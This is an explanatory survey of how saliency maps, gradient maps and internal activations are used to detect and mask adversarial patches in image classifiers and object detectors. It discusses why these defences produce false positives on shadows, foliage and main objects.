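# Saliency-map detection of adversarial patches and its false positives on natural image regions

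## What adversarial patches are and how a saliency map is used to find them

An adversarial patch is a pattern in a small region of an image that an attacker has optimised to change the output of a computer vision model. The attacker can print it as a sticker or poster and put it in front of a camera, without access to the image file. Many defences search for the patch with a saliency map, a grid that scores each location in the image. They cover a region with abnormally high scores and run the model on the rest. But textures, shadow edges and the main object of a photograph can also score high. Covering them removes valid content, sometimes from an image with no patch.

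### The attack

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) demonstrated the attack on a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a classifier (a model that gives each image one label), labeled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers added a printed sticker to the table, VGG16 labeled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the sticker, they pasted a trial pattern into many training images at random positions, sizes and angles, computed how each pixel of the pattern affected the probability of "toaster", adjusted the pixels to raise that probability, and repeated the process. The resulting pattern does not depend on any one image, so the same printout works in scenes the attacker has never seen.

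Most earlier attacks used a faint perturbation, a change to every pixel that is too small for a person to notice. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give a formula for each. If x is the clean image (an image with no adversarial patch in it) and x′ the attacked one, the faint perturbation is

x′ = x + δ

where δ is small at every pixel. The patch attack is

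x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ

Here p is a grid with ones inside the patch region and zeros outside it, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and δ now holds the content of the patch. The first term keeps the image outside the region, and the second puts the patch inside it. The attacker may choose any pixel values within the region, but the region is small. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives its usual size as 1% to 5% of the image.

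The second formula shows why covering a region can work as a defence. Covering every pixel where p equals one removes the whole attack, whereas a faint perturbation has no single region to cover. The formula also shows that any repair can only estimate the region's original content, because the patch has replaced it.

An attacker usually wants a model either to mislabel an object or to miss it. The wrong label may be a specific one, such as "toaster", or any label other than the true one. Attacks that hide objects target object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they recognise. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) trained a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres to hide a person from the detector YOLOv2. YOLOv2 scores each possible box for how likely it is to contain an object, and the most effective patch was trained to lower the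 highest of those scores. It cut recall, here the share of people detected, from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure was 100% by construction because the detector's own boxes on the clean images served as the reference. A patch of random noise left recall at 87.14%, so most of the drop came from the optimised pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

A patch does not have to touch its target. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that makes a detector miss every object in the image, wherever the patch is placed, so a defence cannot search only around objects. Li, Wang and colleagues note in *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) that distance blurs a physical patch and reduces its effect.

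### Feature maps and receptive fields

Most of the models in this literature are convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input and produces one number, an activation, for each filter at each position. The grid of activations that a layer produces for an image is its feature map, and the list of activations at one position is the feature vector at that position. Each layer preserves the layout of the image, so a strong activation in one corner of the feature map comes from roughly the same corner of the image.

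How roughly a saliency map locates a patch depends on the receptive field, the set of image pixels that can influence a given feature. In the first layer, the receptive field is a few pixels wide. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports that it measures 483 by 483 pixels in the last layer of ResNet-50, a common classifier. A small patch can therefore influence most features in that layer, but it affects some more than others because each feature responds far more to the centre of its receptive field than to the margin.

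### Where the saliency map comes from

Gradient maps start from the model's output. Simonyan and colleagues, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), differentiated the score S of a class with respect to every pixel of the image, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The map's value at location (i, j) is the size of that derivative:

M(i, j) = |∂S / ∂x(i, j)|

*Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes high values in a saliency map as marking the pixels where the smallest change would most affect the class score.

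Activation maps use the outputs of the network's internal layers and need no derivative. For example, *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) adds up the activations at each position in an early layer's feature map to get one score per location.

Maps of local image statistics can be computed without a model. A defence can measure the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, or the entropy of a small window, meaning how unpredictable its pixel values are. Defences use these measures because patches tend to be highly textured and unlike natural images. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) builds its defence on this property. Many papers call the brightness differences "gradients", but they are unrelated to the derivative of a model's output.

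### Why a patch tends to stand out

A classifier typically averages its last feature map over all positions and derives the label from the average. Suppose the map has 7 by 7 positions and each contributes one unit of evidence for "banana". If a patch controls four of them, the other 45 still contribute 45 units, so each of the four must contribute more than 11.25 units for "toaster" to outweigh them. A small patch therefore needs unusually large feature values to outweigh the rest of the image.

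Xiang and colleagues measured this on ResNet-50 with a patch covering 3% of the pixels. They computed the final label and the label that each position would have given alone. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, the attack made 56.4% of the single-position labels and 99.1% of the final labels wrong. The other 43.6% of positions still gave the right class, but a minority of very large values outweighed them, as the histograms for the attacked images also show.

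In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) derived a lower bound on how much a patch must change a network's features for an attack to succeed. They divided the largest change that a patch causes in any feature vector by the average length of the clean vectors. For ResNet-50's last feature map, they estimated that this ratio must exceed 2.2, and it did in 99.2% of the test images. The derivation relies on idealised assumptions about training, but the measurements fit it well. The ratio was smaller in layers closer to the input, averaging 3.39 in the last group of layers and 1.05 in the earliest group tested.

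Some defences look for patches in the network's early layers. Han and colleagues argue in *ScaleCert* that a patch must produce strong activations there, since its effect would otherwise fade on the way through the network. They tested this with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, which penalised strong activations in the first layer. At the heaviest penalty, the attack's success rate fell from 85.6% to 7.9%, while the defence still classified 82.1% of inputs correctly. This is good evidence that suppressing first-layer activations is not an effective way to hide a patch, though it does not rule out a cleverer method.

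The explanation so far applies to classifiers. A detector like YOLOv2 makes its predictions cell by cell over a grid, so a patch can hide one person without having to overturn an average over the whole image. The evidence for detectors is observational. In *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) examined 12,000 images and found that the strongest first-layer activations were clustered in patched images and scattered in clean ones.

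Pixel statistics have the weakest basis of the three. Optimisation tends to produce busy patterns, but the averaging argument doesn't imply that a patch must be busy, and Brown and colleagues disguised their patch as a tie-dye design while keeping much of its effectiveness.

The reasoning explains why a patch should score high but not why clean content should score low. Brown and colleagues expected patches to be "much more salient than objects in the real world", but Sharma and colleagues warn that the intended object is sometimes highly active in the map too.

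### From map to repaired image

Defences differ in detail, but most follow this order:

1. Compute the saliency map.
2. Apply a saliency threshold, β, and mark every location above it. Often β is a fraction of the map's maximum, so that β = 0.5 marks each location with at least half the highest score.
3. Group the marked locations into regions, for instance with a clustering algorithm or by counting marks inside a sliding window. A region with enough marks becomes a patch candidate.
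4. Check each candidate (many defences skip this). The usual test covers the candidate, runs the model, and compares the output with the original one. A clean image should keep its output after losing a small region, and an attacked image should not.
5. Combine the remaining candidates into a mask, the set of pixels to cover or replace. Some defences paint the mask in a plain colour. Others use inpainting, which fills it with content estimated from the surroundings.
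6. Run the model again on the altered image and use the new output.

When the threshold is a fraction β of the maximum score, the highest-scoring location always passes, whether or not the image holds a patch. The defence therefore depends on grouping to tell a dense cluster from scattered peaks. *PAD* (2024), a defence that combines two maps of image content, relies on this difference. On clean images, the high values left after thresholding are usually scattered, and a clean-up step erodes them before they can enter the mask. The choice of β also matters. When Byrd Victorica and colleagues counted marked locations in 3,334 ImageNet photographs with and without patches, the counts separated the two groups at some values of β and overlapped at others.

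A false positive therefore arises at thresholding and grouping, when clean content becomes a patch candidate. At that point it has only used computing time. It does harm if the defence then covers the region and the model runs without it, which a good check beforehand can prevent. However, the check can fail if the candidate contains the main object, because covering that object may change the output just as removing a patch would.

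Some systems decide whether an image is suspicious before they search for a region. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes one for autonomous vehicles that tolerates false alarms in its first stage because the second stage may find nothing to cover and leave the frame unchanged. A system that only raises an alarm has no second stage to do this, so the harm from a false alarm depends on how the operator responds.

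### Detection, localisation and recovery

Detection decides whether an image contains a patch, localisation finds where it is, and recovery restores the output that the model would have given without it. A defence can detect patches without doing the other two. SpaNN, for example, reduces its analysis to one score per image. Xiang and colleagues define recovery as requiring a defended model D to return the true label y for both the clean image x and the attacked image x′, so that D(x) = D(x′) = y, and they call this harder than detecting an attack. For recovery, defences that cover the patch need a mask that hides enough of it while leaving enough of the rest of the image visible. Live systems often need recovery despite the difficulty. In their work on video, Han and colleagues reject detection without recovery because driving and surveillance systems must act on the output in real time.

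The three tasks call for different ways of counting false positives. An image-level count is the number of clean images that the defence flags as attacked. *Jujutsu* (2021), a two-stage defence for classifiers, reports its false-positive rate this way. A region-level count includes each wrongly marked area separately. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of physical patch attacks, includes a region-level error analysis of detectors trained to find patches. The objects these detectors confidently mistook for patches were mostly colourful and highly textured.

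Pixel-level counting asks how much of the mask lies on clean content. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives Matter*, blame such errors on defences' lack of semantic understanding, and they propose the following measure, summed over all test images:

FP pixel ratio = masked pixels outside the true patch / all masked pixels

The measured error depends heavily on the denominator. If a mask covers 10,000 pixels of a one-megapixel image and 4,000 of them lie outside the patch, the error is 40% of the mask but only 0.4% of the whole image, which would look negligible. In the examples that Jing and colleagues show, existing defences erased human faces and shop windows without affecting pedestrian detection, so a test of detection accuracy alone would have missed the loss.

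They also report an image-level ratio, which counts an image as a false positive when the wrongly masked pixels exceed 10% of the correctly masked ones. On attacked images, this ratio measures how far the mask extends beyond a real patch, unlike the rate in *Jujutsu*, which measures how often the defence raises an alarm when no patch is present.

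## Finding patches with gradient maps

Researchers first used gradient maps to explain a classifier's output, and defences against patches borrowed them later. The class whose score S a defence differentiates is normally the one that the model predicted. A colour image has three values at each pixel and so three derivatives, of which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* keeps the largest in size:

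M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S / ∂x(i, j, c)|

Here c is the red, green or blue channel. The map approximates the class score near the image x as a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where the weights w are the derivatives. This approximation holds only for small changes, so the map may not predict how the score changes when a defence covers a whole region.

Simonyan and colleagues also used the map to locate ordinary objects. They took the top 5% of the map's values as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, and a segmentation algorithm then used colour to find the rest of the object. The network had been trained only on image labels, not object positions. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, the method failed on 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. A defence that uses this map to search for patches therefore tends to find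 the main object when there is no patch.

### SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Raw gradient maps are noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the derivative at one pixel fluctuated sharply, even though the classifier kept giving the right label. They also observed that a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average. If a defence sets its saliency threshold as a fraction of the map's maximum, a single extreme pixel can raise the threshold for the whole image.

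SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of n copies of the image, each with different random noise added:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel-value range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, since nobody has a correct map to compare them with. Each copy needs its own backward pass, which makes SmoothGrad slow.

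Guided backpropagation changes how the derivative travels back through the network. Most convolutional networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Let a be the input to such a unit and g the derivative that arrives from the layer above. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the rules side by side:

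- Ordinary gradient: pass g back if a > 0, otherwise pass back 0.
- Guided backpropagation: pass g back if a > 0 and g > 0, otherwise pass back 0.

The extra condition in guided backpropagation removes signals from units that lower the score. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the method, notes that the result is no longer a true gradient. In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background. It also seemed the worst at telling apart two objects in the same image, which is a weakness for patch detection because the method has to separate a patch from the object beside it.

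Grad-CAM moves the calculation from the pixels to a feature map, usually that of the last convolutional layer. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes three steps. Differentiate the class score with respect to each channel of the feature map, a channel being the grid that one filter produces. Average the derivatives over all positions to get one weight per channel. Then add up the channels according to their weights and set negative totals to zero:

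αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Aₖ is channel k and Z is the number of positions. The map tends to be more specific to the class than raw pixel gradients, but its resolution is limited to that of the layer. With a layer of 7 by 7 positions and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value represents a block of 32 by 32 pixels, which is about the size of a patch covering 2% of the image.

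### Hayes's defence

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, built one of the earliest defences against patches. Hayes compared the patch to a watermark that the defender has to find and remove. The search relies on the difference between a dense cluster of high values and scattered peaks. The defence turns a dense cluster into a mask as follows:

1. Compute a guided backpropagation map for the label that the model predicted.
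2. Mark the pixels that pass a fixed saliency threshold.
3. Close small holes between the marks with dilation and erosion, two operations that grow and shrink the marked areas.
4. Group touching marks into regions and discard every region smaller than a second threshold.
5. Repeat the hole-closing step, set all pixels in the remaining regions to zero, and classify the altered image.

The mask is therefore plain black. Hayes used inpainting only in experiments that gave the defence the patch's location. The inpainting method is fast and works inwards from the edge of the region, estimating each pixel from its known neighbours. The recovery rate, the share of successfully attacked images on which the defence restores the model's original output, was lower when the defence had to find the patch itself. For a "toaster" patch covering 2% of the image, the rate was 97.1% with the location given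 and 95.9% without it. For a patch covering 10%, the rates were 88.7% and 53.8%. The map isn't responsible for the whole gap, since the two versions also fill the region differently.

Weak attacks were harder to remove than strong ones. Hayes tested LaVAN, an attack that optimises a patch for one particular image and position. When LaVAN had to reach 90% confidence in a chosen label, the defence recovered 98.0% of images with a 2% patch. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, the defence recovered 63.0%. Hayes attributes this to the defence needing a strong gradient signal, which a barely successful patch doesn't produce.

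Hayes reports that the defence caused errors in 12% of cases on clean images. VGG-19's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 65.4%, roughly that of VGG-11, a much shallower network. The 12% is consistent with this drop if it refers to images that VGG-19 had classified correctly, because 8.8 percentage points is about 12% of 74.2%. Hayes used a sample of only 400 images.

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) found more damage in a larger test. While developing a rival defence in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, they ran Hayes's defence on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The accuracy of their classifier, Inception v3, fell from 75.6% to 52.8% on clean images. They attribute the loss to the map, which marks the main object when there is no patch, so the defence alters that object. Part of the difference from Hayes's result may come from the choice of classifier.

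Their results on attacked images support this explanation. With a patch covering about 2% of the image, the defended classifier was correct 67.7% of the time, 15 percentage points more than on clean images. Naseer and colleagues placed the patches near the border, where they were unlikely to cover the object. The patch probably drew the mask away from the object, so the classifier could still recognise the object.

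Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that attackers who know how Hayes's defence works can easily defeat it, so the defence is now mainly of historical interest.

### SentiNet and the transplant test

Hayes's defence covers whatever survives the two thresholds, without checking whether it is a patch. Covering a candidate and seeing whether the label changes is a poor check when the candidate contains the main object, because hiding that object can also change the label. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) instead pastes the candidate into other photographs. A patch that works in any scene should still produce its label there, but a small piece of an ordinary object usually won't, because the rest of the photograph has more influence on the label.

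SentiNet first isolates a candidate region by computing a Grad-CAM map for the predicted label and keeping everything above 15% of the maximum. This low threshold often captures the real object along with the patch, so SentiNet tries to subtract the object. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into regions, the classifier labels each one, and SentiNet selects the two highest-confidence labels that differ from the original prediction. It then makes a Grad-CAM mask for each of these labels and removes the overlap from the first mask. In a face recognition example, the first mask covered both the attacker's pattern and the face, and the subtraction left only the pattern.

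SentiNet pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them receive the original label. A large region can disrupt an image just by hiding its object, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise in place of the region's content and records the classifier's average confidence. A patch should score high on both measures, because its content changes many labels while noise of the same shape leaves the classifier confident. SentiNet fits a curve to the values from clean images, without needing examples of attacks, and flags any image that lies too far beyond it.

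Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on VGG-16 with the "toaster" patch. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 333 of these attacks (98.5%). It also flagged 4.8% of clean images. In a video test with a printed patch beside a banana, it detected 93.7% of the 541 patched frames and raised a false alarm on 9.8% of the 610 clean ones. Chou and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over several frames, and in their video a vote every ten frames removed the errors.

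SentiNet's false-positive rate was highest in a test on a road-sign detector, where it flagged 13.1% of clean images. The attacker had planted a backdoor during training that a yellow flower triggered, but SentiNet searched for the suspicious region in the same way. Chou and colleagues think the likely cause of the high rate was the detector's coarse map, which had only 12 by 12 positions. The masks therefore probably included unrelated parts of the image.

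The toaster patches in these tests covered about 25% of the image, far more than the usual 1% to 5%. *Jujutsu* tests SentiNet on smaller patches (5% to 7% of the image), with ResNet-50 as the classifier. SentiNet detected 73.0% of the attacks and flagged 7.7% of clean images. *Jujutsu* attributes the missed attacks to the subtraction step, which deletes the patch whenever it lies in an area that the maps for several labels share. This is a competitor's test, but the explanation is plausible, since a Grad-CAM map is too coarse to separate a small patch cleanly from a neighbouring object.

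### Jujutsu

*Jujutsu* keeps the transplant test but finds the candidate differently. It computes a SmoothGrad map for the predicted label and applies an average filter, which replaces each value with the mean of the 51-by-51-pixel window around it. This flattens isolated peaks on natural features but preserves the dense cluster on a patch. *Jujutsu* draws a square box around the highest remaining point, 102 pixels wide and covering about 20% of the image. In a test with patches covering 10% of the image, the filter raised the detection rate from 91.9% to 98.4%.

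Next, *Jujutsu* takes two clean photographs from a held-out set, which the attacker has not seen. It computes the same kind of map for each photograph and pastes the content of the box over the least salient part. If B is the content of the box, f the classifier, x the original image, and z₁ and z₂ the two photographs, *Jujutsu* flags x only when

f(z₁ with B) = f(z₂ with B) = f(x)

The content is pasted into the least salient part of the photograph because it might otherwise hide the photograph's own object. In one example, part of a sloth bear was pasted over the object in another photograph, and the classifier labelled the result "sloth bear". Using the least salient part instead of a random one cut the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 1.55%.

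A flagged image goes to a repair stage, where a generative network inpaints the box. If the label stays the same after the repair, *Jujutsu* classifies the image as unpatched and withdraws the alarm. The following results are for patches covering 5% to 7% of the image. The last column gives the false-positive rate when the repair stage replaces the whole box.

| Dataset | Content | Attacks detected by transplant test | Clean images flagged by transplant test | Clean images flagged after repair |
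|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | objects, 1,000 classes | 93.4–99.7% | 3.8–4.2% | 1.7% |
| ImageNette | objects, 10 classes | 99.9–100% | 8.1–9.2% | 0.9% |
| CelebA | faces, 307 people | 69.1–99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Places365 | scenes, 365 classes | 98.9–99.3% | 0.5–0.6% | 0.2% |

The false positives come mostly from the two object datasets, where the box can contain an entire object such as a small bird. In one case, *Jujutsu* moved a whole chihuahua into a photograph of a dowitcher, a wading bird. The classifier reasonably labeled the new image a chihuahua, but this matched the original image's label and triggered an alarm. On faces and scenes, the box usually holds only a fragment, which is rarely enough to determine the label of another image. The test therefore distinguishes a patch from part of an object much better than from a whole object.

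The size of the box controls much of this trade-off. When the box grew from 12% to 30% of the image, the detection rate after repair rose from 91.9% to 99.1%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.08% to 7.8%. Using more held-out photographs lowers both rates, because all of them must receive the original label. Going from one photograph to three lowered the false-positive rate from 4.8% to 0.8% and the detection rate from 98.8% to 96.4%.

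The repair stage can also cancel a correct detection. If it replaces only some of the pixels in the box, enough of the patch may remain to keep the label wrong. On ImageNet, the final detection rate was 53.7% when the repair replaced a quarter of the pixels and 96.9% when it replaced the whole box. Even after a full repair, the classifier was correct on only 77.5% of the attacked ImageNet images.

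A printed patch gave similar results. In videos of a mobile phone with and without the patch beside it, *Jujutsu* detected 95.9% of successful attacks and flagged 5.5% of clean frames when it repaired the whole box. The box had to be 142 pixels wide, larger than in the digital tests, because the printed patch took up more of the picture.

The transplant test assumes that the attacker wants one specific label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the same patch may produce different labels in different photographs, and the comparison fails. As a workaround, *Jujutsu* skipped the transplant test and repaired the most salient box in every image. The classifier then labeled 55.2% of attacked images correctly, but the false-positive rate on clean images was 44%, because filling the most salient region often changed their labels.

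The test also assumes that the patch works in more than one image. A LaVAN patch is specific to its image and position, and Naseer and colleagues report that it loses its effect if shifted even slightly. Such a patch would probably not change the labels of the held-out photographs, so the test would misclassify it as an ordinary feature. *Jujutsu* limits its claims to universal patches, which an attacker can print once and use anywhere.

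To test whether an attacker could design a universal patch that the map overlooks, *Jujutsu*'s developers trained patches to fool the classifier while keeping the patches' saliency low. The average attack success rate fell from 99% to 4.9%. Chou and colleagues similarly found that shrinking a patch's footprint on the Grad-CAM map weakened the attack. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the defence's own developers designed the attacks. The attack on *Jujutsu* was also simplified to average 5 noisy copies per map instead of 50, because the full version would have taken an estimated 540 days to train a patch for a single dataset.

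### Concept-Based Masking

The defence in *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer kind of explanation and has no detection step. It ranks groups of internal features instead of taking the derivative at each pixel, but like Hayes's defence, it suppresses whatever the explanation marks as most influential.

The explanation comes from a method called CRAFT. For each class, CRAFT collects images that the classifier assigns to that class and breaks down the classifier's internal activations on them into a small set of recurring patterns called concepts. A concept might correspond to a dog's ears or the texture of its fur. The defence then ranks the concepts by their Sobol index, which measures how much of the variation in the classifier's output each one explains. Given a new image, it takes the two top-ranked concepts for the predicted class, maps where each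 is active, and blurs the top 5% of pixels in each map. Mehrotra and colleagues expect a patch to activate at least one of these concepts strongly, so the defence should blur the patch without needing to estimate its size or position.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested Concept-Based Masking on ImageNette with a ResNet-50 classifier and compared it with *PatchCleanser* (2021), which masks parts of the image in turn and combines the resulting predictions. Robust accuracy, here the accuracy on successfully attacked images, was 94.4%, 96.0% and 95.9% with Concept-Based Masking for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, and 92.2%, 91.2% and 90.3% with *PatchCleanser*. Accuracy on clean images was 97.9% with Concept-Based Masking, 96.9% with *PatchCleanser* and 99.8% with no defence. The comparison is limited because they reduced *PatchCleanser*'s mask setting from six to three to make the set-ups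 comparable. Unlike Concept-Based Masking, *PatchCleanser* also offers a mathematical guarantee against patches up to a given size.

The loss of 1.9 percentage points on clean images is small for a defence that blurs part of every image, but it depends on how much the defence blurs. At 1% of pixels per concept, clean accuracy was 99.6%, but robust accuracy dropped to between 52% and 62%. At 10%, robust accuracy was at least 95.6% for all three patch sizes, and clean accuracy fell to 95.6%. Adding concepts reduced clean accuracy even more, from 97.0% with one concept to 91.2% with five when 10% of pixels were blurred in each map. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this to the loss of regions that the classifier needs to recognise the class.

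ImageNette has only ten classes, so a classifier can lose much of an image's detail and still choose the right one. *Jujutsu*'s robust accuracy was 95.5% on ImageNette and 77.5% on the full ImageNet, and Concept-Based Masking's accuracy may drop similarly on the larger dataset. Mehrotra and colleagues have not yet tested Concept-Based Masking against adaptive attacks, and acknowledge that an attacker could try to design a patch that manipulates the concepts.

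## Finding patches with activations inside the network

Unlike a gradient map, an activation map needs only the forward pass that the model runs anyway. It can also come from an early layer, where activations respond to simple features such as edges and colours, regardless of the label the model predicts. Han and colleagues chose the first layer for Themis, their defence for video. They argue that clean images also have important features in the deep layers, and that distinguishing these from a patch would take more computation.

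### Themis

Themis looks for a dense cluster of strong activations, covers it, and checks whether the output changes. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image and keep the feature map of the first layer. Byrd Victorica and colleagues, who built their own version of Themis for comparison, add up the channels to get one value M(i, j) at each position.
2. Mark every position where M(i, j) ≥ β · max(M).
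3. Slide a square window over the map, one position at a time. The window is as large as the largest patch the defender expects. If the marked share of the window exceeds a second threshold, θ, the window becomes a patch candidate.
4. Where candidates overlap by more than 30%, keep only the central one.
5. Set the pixels of one candidate to zero and run the model again. Do this for each candidate separately.
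6. Compare the outputs.

Han and colleagues set β to 0.75 and θ to 0.85. In their preliminary study, they marked a fixed number of the strongest activations. Sorting activations is slow in hardware, so Themis approximates this method by using a fraction of the maximum activation.

The comparison in step 6 assumes that a single patch controls the output. Suppose a classifier labels an attacked photograph of a dog "toaster", and Themis finds three candidates: the dog's collar, a bush and the patch. Covering the collar or the bush doesn't change the label, but covering the patch changes it to "dog". When exactly one label differs from all the others, Themis treats the candidate that was covered to produce it as the patch and returns that label. If there is only one candidate, Themis compares the new label with the original one. In all other cases, it treats the image as clean and returns the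 most common label.

This rule can go wrong on a clean photograph. If one candidate lies on the dog's head, covering it might change the label to "cushion", while covering any of the others leaves it as "dog". Themis would then treat the head as a patch and return "cushion". Han and colleagues accept that the rule makes errors but describe them as rare. The rule can also miss an attack that uses two patches, each strong enough to fool the model alone, because the label stays the same when only one is covered.

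Han and colleagues tested both assumptions behind Themis: that strong activations cluster on a patch, and that covering a cluster is safe. In the first test, the 200 strongest activations formed a single cluster in about 86% of patched images and more than three clusters in about 80% of clean ones. In the second, covering a cluster raised an object detector's detection rate on attacked objects from 17.9% to 72.8% and left the rate on clean objects at 97.4%. Clustering alone would be a weak test, since about a fifth of clean images had three clusters or fewer. Much of the protection for clean images comes from the check on the output.

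In the full tests, Themis raised the detection rate on attacked images from 11.9% to 96.2% on FLIC (people in film stills) and from 22.8% to 91.4% on COCO (everyday photographs). Its masks on COCO covered only 50% of the patch area on average, so hiding half of a patch is often enough to disable it. In videos of people wearing a T-shirt with a printed patch, the rate rose from 4.4% to at least 93.8%.

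### Why a relative threshold always marks something

The following grid shows invented values of a first-layer map, one for each position. The 1s are background, the column of 5s is the edge of a shadow, the block of 4s is foliage, and the block of 10s is an adversarial patch.

```
1  5  1  4  4  4  1  1
1  5  1  4  4  4  1  1
1  5  1  4  4  4  1  1
1  5  1  1  1  1  1  1
1  5  1  1  1 10 10 10
1  5  1  1  1 10 10 10
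1  5  1  1  1 10 10 10
1  5  1  1  1  1  1  1
```

With β = 0.6 and a maximum of 10, the threshold is 6, so only the nine patch cells are marked. A 3 by 3 window over the patch contains only marked cells. Moving it by one cell leaves at most six of the nine marked, or 67%, which is below θ = 0.8. The patch is therefore the only candidate, which is correct.

If we replace the patch with background, the maximum falls to 5 and the threshold to 3, so the shadow edge and the foliage both pass. The edge fills only three of the nine cells in a window, so it doesn't become a candidate. The foliage fills all nine and becomes one, although the foliage itself hasn't changed. In the first grid, the patch kept it below the threshold by raising the maximum.

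Since the highest value always passes a relative threshold, the search always picks out some region of the map, even when nothing in the image is unusual. Tests on attacked images can understate this problem, because a strong patch keeps the search from picking out natural regions that it would flag in a clean image.

Raising β helps only in some cases. At Han and colleagues' setting of 0.75, the threshold in the clean grid is 3.75 and the foliage still passes. At 0.9 only the shadow edge passes, so no window is full enough to become a candidate. But if the foliage had the 5s and the edge the 4s, the foliage would become a candidate at every value of β. A high β also makes real patches harder to find, because the activations on a patch are uneven and only the strongest would pass.

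In the clean grid, the output check would probably rule out the foliage as a patch, because covering a bush rarely changes what a model detects elsewhere in the picture.

PatchGuard, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, works in the last layers of a network. It uses networks with small receptive fields, so a patch can affect only a few positions in the feature map. For each class, it slides a window over the map and masks the region with the most evidence for that class. Every image has such a region, so PatchGuard also masks parts of images that contain no patch. When Yu and colleagues applied it to an ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 76.1% to 67.0%. Some of this loss may have occurred because PatchGuard was designed for networks with smaller receptive fields.

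### Z-Mask

One alternative is to compare each activation with its usual value on clean images instead of with the maximum of the same image. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, built a defence called Z-Mask on this idea. For each channel of a layer, they record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations h over a set of clean images. Given a new image, Z-Mask computes

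z = (h − μ) / σ

which measures how many standard deviations an activation lies from its usual value. Suppose that the mean in the illustrative grid is 2 and the standard deviation is also 2. The patch then scores 4, the shadow edge 1.5 and the foliage 1. A fixed cut-off of 3 would mark the patch in the first grid and nothing at all in the second.

Single positions can still score high by chance, so Z-Mask smooths the scores with a series of averaging windows, starting with the largest. It multiplies each stage's result by the previous stage's result, scaled to a maximum of 1. The large windows find broad regions with high scores, and the small ones sharpen the outline within them. In the grid, averaging over 3 by 3 cells leaves the centre of the patch at 4 but lowers the shadow edge from 1.5 to about 0.2.

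Z-Mask does this in several layers and combines the results into two maps, one from shallow layers only and one that includes deep layers. The shallow map locates high activations precisely but separates patches poorly from natural features. The deep map is blurred but separates them well, because natural over-activations fade on the way through the network, as Rossolini and colleagues found. This fits the measurements by Yu and colleagues, in which the effect of a patch grew with depth. Z-Mask keeps only the areas that are high in both maps. It then averages the combined score over the proposed mask region and applies the mask only if that average exceeds a fixed threshold. It can therefore leave every pixel of a clean image unmasked, which is impossible at the search stage with a purely relative threshold.

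The comparison with clean images might also explain why a deep map doesn't just highlight the main object. The clean reference images contain objects too, so the mean and standard deviation include ordinary activations on an object. An image unlike the reference set could still score high throughout.

Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask on driving scenes, everyday photographs and images of printed patches, and report that it detects and masks patches better than earlier methods. They fit the eight parameters of its final stage on labelled examples and choose the masking threshold by weighing detected attacks against false alarms. Byrd Victorica and colleagues object that the best thresholds for methods of this kind vary with the dataset, the model and the attack, so a defender may have to reset them when any of these changes.

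### Clipping feature norms

It is also possible to weaken strong activations without deciding where the patch is. Yu and colleagues insert a clipping step between the blocks of a network. If f(i, j) is the feature vector at one position, its norm ‖f(i, j)‖ is its length, and m is the average length over the whole map, the step replaces the vector with

g(i, j) = f(i, j) / ‖f(i, j)‖ × min(‖f(i, j)‖, α · m)

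The vector keeps its direction, but its length can't exceed α times the average. Yu and colleagues recommend an α between 1.0 and 1.1, so the limit is close to the average.

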